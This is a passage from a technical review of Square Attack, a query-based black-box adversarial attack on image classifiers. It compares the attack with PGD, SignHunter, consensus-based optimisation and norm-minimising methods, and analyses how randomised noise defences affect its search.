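| TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy and robustness | 93.33% | 92.58% |

Square Attack reduced the first network's robust accuracy to within 0.12 percentage points of the best result and set a new record on the second network. SignHunter left the first network with a robust accuracy of 91.47%.

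It is not clear how much the restarts contributed. In a separate test on the first network, ten single runs averaged 87.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but on a smaller set of 1,000 images, so this average is not comparable with the result with restarts. The small spread suggests that one run already succeeds on most of the images that another would.

The evidence on logit pairing is more varied. The term here covers clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the scores of pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large scores. Both looked robust until other researchers broke them by restarting PGD up to 10,000 times. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, run once and with many restarts (10,000 on MNIST, 100 on CIFAR-10), and under three black-box attacks. Square Attack ran once, with 20,000 queries. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 on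 MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | PGD, once | PGD, restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

The squeezed MNIST network has a robust accuracy of 70.6% against a single run of PGD but 2.6% against a single run of Square Attack. With the other two black-box attacks alone, both MNIST networks would have looked moderately or very robust.

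But PGD with restarts beats Square Attack on three of the four networks. On the squeezed CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 7.2%, when the true figure is at most 1.7%. This is a good reason to run it alongside gradient attacks. The standard version of AutoAttack does so, running Square Attack last on the images that three gradient attacks have failed to break.

### Comparisons with newer optimisers

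Roith and colleagues give the most direct recent comparison in their study of consensus-based optimisation (CBO), which keeps a group of candidate perturbations, moves each one towards a weighted average that favours the best, and adds random noise. The table compares three versions of CBO, a simpler method and Square Attack on the same three networks as before, with a budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the results for Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, in that order.

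| Method | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO on coarse tiles | 1.5%, 0.1%, 0.01% | 417, 250, 140 | 120, 70, 10 |
| CBO on the size and position of 50 squares | 20.9%, 9.5%, 4.5% | 380, 293, 182 | 20, 10, 10 |
| CBO with Square Attack's random squares as noise | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 227, 96, 40 | 30, 10, 5 |
| One candidate on coarse tiles, kept if better | 2.7%, 0.4%, 0.0% | 510, 218, 67 | 63, 32, 4 |
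| Square Attack | 0.3%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 197, 73, 31 | 24, 11, 1 |

Square Attack has the lowest average on all three networks, but Roith and colleagues did not run it themselves. They copied its row from the 2020 paper and the row above it from another older study. Their own runs on coarse tiles used 10,000 images, ten times as many as the 2020 test. They took the network weights from PyTorch, which has since released a second set for the ResNet-50, so the copied and new figures may not be for the same network.

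The copying matters more for Bandits, because Roith and colleagues list its originally published figures. These include an 8.4% failure rate on VGG-16-BN, which fell to 2.0% once the bug was fixed.

The two simplest methods in the table share Square Attack's basic loop, in which they keep one candidate and accept a random change only if it helps. The one that works on coarse tiles draws its changes from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large ones. It needs two to three times as many queries as Square Attack. Since the basic loop is the same, much of the difference must come from Square Attack's initialization, its squares and their schedule.

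Using Square Attack's squares cuts CBO's average on the ResNet-50 from 293 queries to 96, with no failures. Roith and colleagues tested whether the group of candidates still helps in this version. On 50 images, candidates that drifted towards their common average needed fewer queries than candidates that wandered independently. But averaging several patterns of stripes and squares gives a pattern that no longer uses the full budget at every pixel, and in a test with five candidates, the loss improved as the average moved closer to the single best candidate. This gives some support to Square Attack's practice of keeping every value at the edge of its range.

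The gap is wider for targeted attacks. On Inception v3, CBO on coarse tiles failed on 3.5% of the images and averaged 14,478 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported an average of 4,584 for Square Attack with the same budget and query limit. Roith and colleagues conclude that their method suits easier problems.

CBO came closest to Square Attack on the first of the two MNIST networks. With a million queries per image each, CBO reduced robust accuracy to 88.53% and Square Attack to 88.25%. CBO changed the pixels directly and used no squares, so the choice of update seems to matter little with a small image and that many queries.

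Two other studies from 2026 do not show how Square Attack ranks, because their main comparisons leave it out. Xu (2026), in *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations*, includes it only as a separate reference, on the grounds that its objective and stopping rule differ from those of general-purpose optimisers. Zarzecki and Arabas cite it as related work but test evolutionary algorithms and similar methods instead. Their runs allow 500 rounds of 500 candidates, or 250,000 queries per image, which is far from the setting Square Attack was designed for. Oe and colleagues ran Square Attack themselves, so their superpixel comparison is stronger evidence than one that copies its results from another paper.

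### The cost of using the whole budget

Square Attack treats the budget as a limit and spends nearly all of it at every step. Norm-minimising attacks also try to make the change small. Xu uses a loss of this kind for targeted attacks:

$$L=\max\Bigl(\max_{k\neq t}G_k-G_t,\ \kappa\Bigr)+\lambda\|\delta\|,\qquad \kappa=-0.001,$$

where $G_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $\lambda$ sets how much size matters. Once the target leads by 0.001, the first term stops falling, and only a smaller perturbation lowers the loss. Square Attack has no such term and stops at the first misclassified image.

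A perturbation that moves every value of a 224-pixel colour image by 0.05 has an ℓ2 size of 19.4, whether the attack took one query or 9,000. A much smaller perturbation is enough for most images. At 4/255, where the ℓ2 size is 6.1, less than a third as large, the attack still fooled 99.7% of the images that the ResNet-50 classified correctly.

Xu's method estimates a gradient from random samples around the current image and shrinks the sampling radius over time. On a ResNet-50, it reached the least likely class on 78 of 100 ImageNet images, with an average perturbation of 35.8. Xu scales pixels from −1 to 1, so this is about 17.9 on the scale used here, slightly below Square Attack's 19.4. A competing method in the same test produced perturbations of about 14 but succeeded on only 67 images. Making a classifier choose the least likely class is much harder than causing any mistake, so minimising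 the norm probably has a larger advantage in untargeted attacks.

On CIFAR-10, Xu's targeted perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of about 0.84, while changing every pixel value by the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. The classifiers differ, so the comparison is only rough.

The other way to get a small change is to trim it after the attack succeeds. Once the pixel-by-pixel search of Zarzecki and Arabas has fooled the classifier, it runs a binary search on each changed value in turn to find the smallest change that keeps the image misclassified. This takes several queries per value, which is too many for an attack that changes thousands of values and is designed to save queries. Starting with a smaller $\epsilon$ is simpler, but it means running the attack again.

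None of this matters much for testing defences, because an adversarial example at the edge of the budget counts as much as one close to the original image. It does matter to an attacker who wants the change to go unnoticed, or to a researcher who wants to know how close the nearest misclassified input is.

### Defenders who add noise

A defender can make the scores that attackers compare unreliable, for example by adding a little random noise to the image at each query. The noise barely affects ordinary use but changes the margin slightly each time. Square Attack keeps a square only if the loss falls below the lowest value so far, and the noise makes this rule fail in three ways.

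Noise in the measured margin causes the attack to make wrong decisions about single squares. Suppose the noise gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.1, and a square truly lowers the margin by 0.03. The new measurement is lower than one earlier measurement only 58% of the time. A square that raises the margin by 0.03 is accepted 42% of the time. Without noise, the figures would be 100% and 0%.

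The stored margin also drifts below the true one, because the attack keeps the lowest margin it has measured and never measures that image again. After 100 proposals that leave the true margin unchanged, the stored value is the lowest of 100 noisy measurements and is typically about 0.25 too low. The search then rejects nearly every proposal, and it accepts a square that truly lowers the margin by 0.1 only about 8% of the time.

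Finally, the attack may stop too early. If the true margin is 0.2, each query has a 2.3% chance of producing a wrong label, and the chance of at least one wrong label over 100 queries is 90%. The attack then returns an adversarial example that the classifier would classify correctly on most later queries. An evaluation has to query the final image several times to exclude such cases.

An attacker can average repeated queries, but this takes many of them. In the example, judging a change of 0.03 correctly 98% of the time takes about 89 queries for each of the two images, and a budget of 10,000 queries would cover only about 110 squares. The large squares used early in the attack tend to change the margin more, so noise should hinder the attack most on hard images that need many small corrections. Attacks that estimate gradients from tiny probes are even more vulnerable to noise. *Random Noise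 Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* relates the protection to the size of the defender's noise relative to the attacker's probe, and Square Attack's steps are as large as the perturbation bound permits.

Directly changing the scores avoids the early stops. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all scores by a random factor, which never changes the predicted label. If the true margin falls from 1.0 to 0.9 while the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the attacker sees the margin rise from 0.50 to 0.54 and discards a good square.

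Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one randomised defence, post-averaging, which averages the network's output over random points on several spheres around the image. Its developers had measured its robustness with PGD. The table gives its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 under PGD and under Square Attack with an initial fraction of 0.3.

| Dataset | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 15.8% |
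| ImageNet | 76.1% | 0.4% |

The defence's randomness did not stop the attack, probably because averaging over many points removes most of the noise from each answer. The comparison with PGD is mainly evidence that the gradients are misleading. It doesn't measure how much the remaining noise slowed the search, since there was no run against the same network with the randomness switched off. The supplement also doesn't mention repeated queries of the final images, so some of the successes may be lucky draws, though luck is unlikely to explain most of such a large drop in accuracy.

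Square Attack is not the usual test for randomised defences. AutoAttack has a separate version for them, which leaves out Square Attack and runs gradient attacks that average the gradient over 20 random draws at each step.
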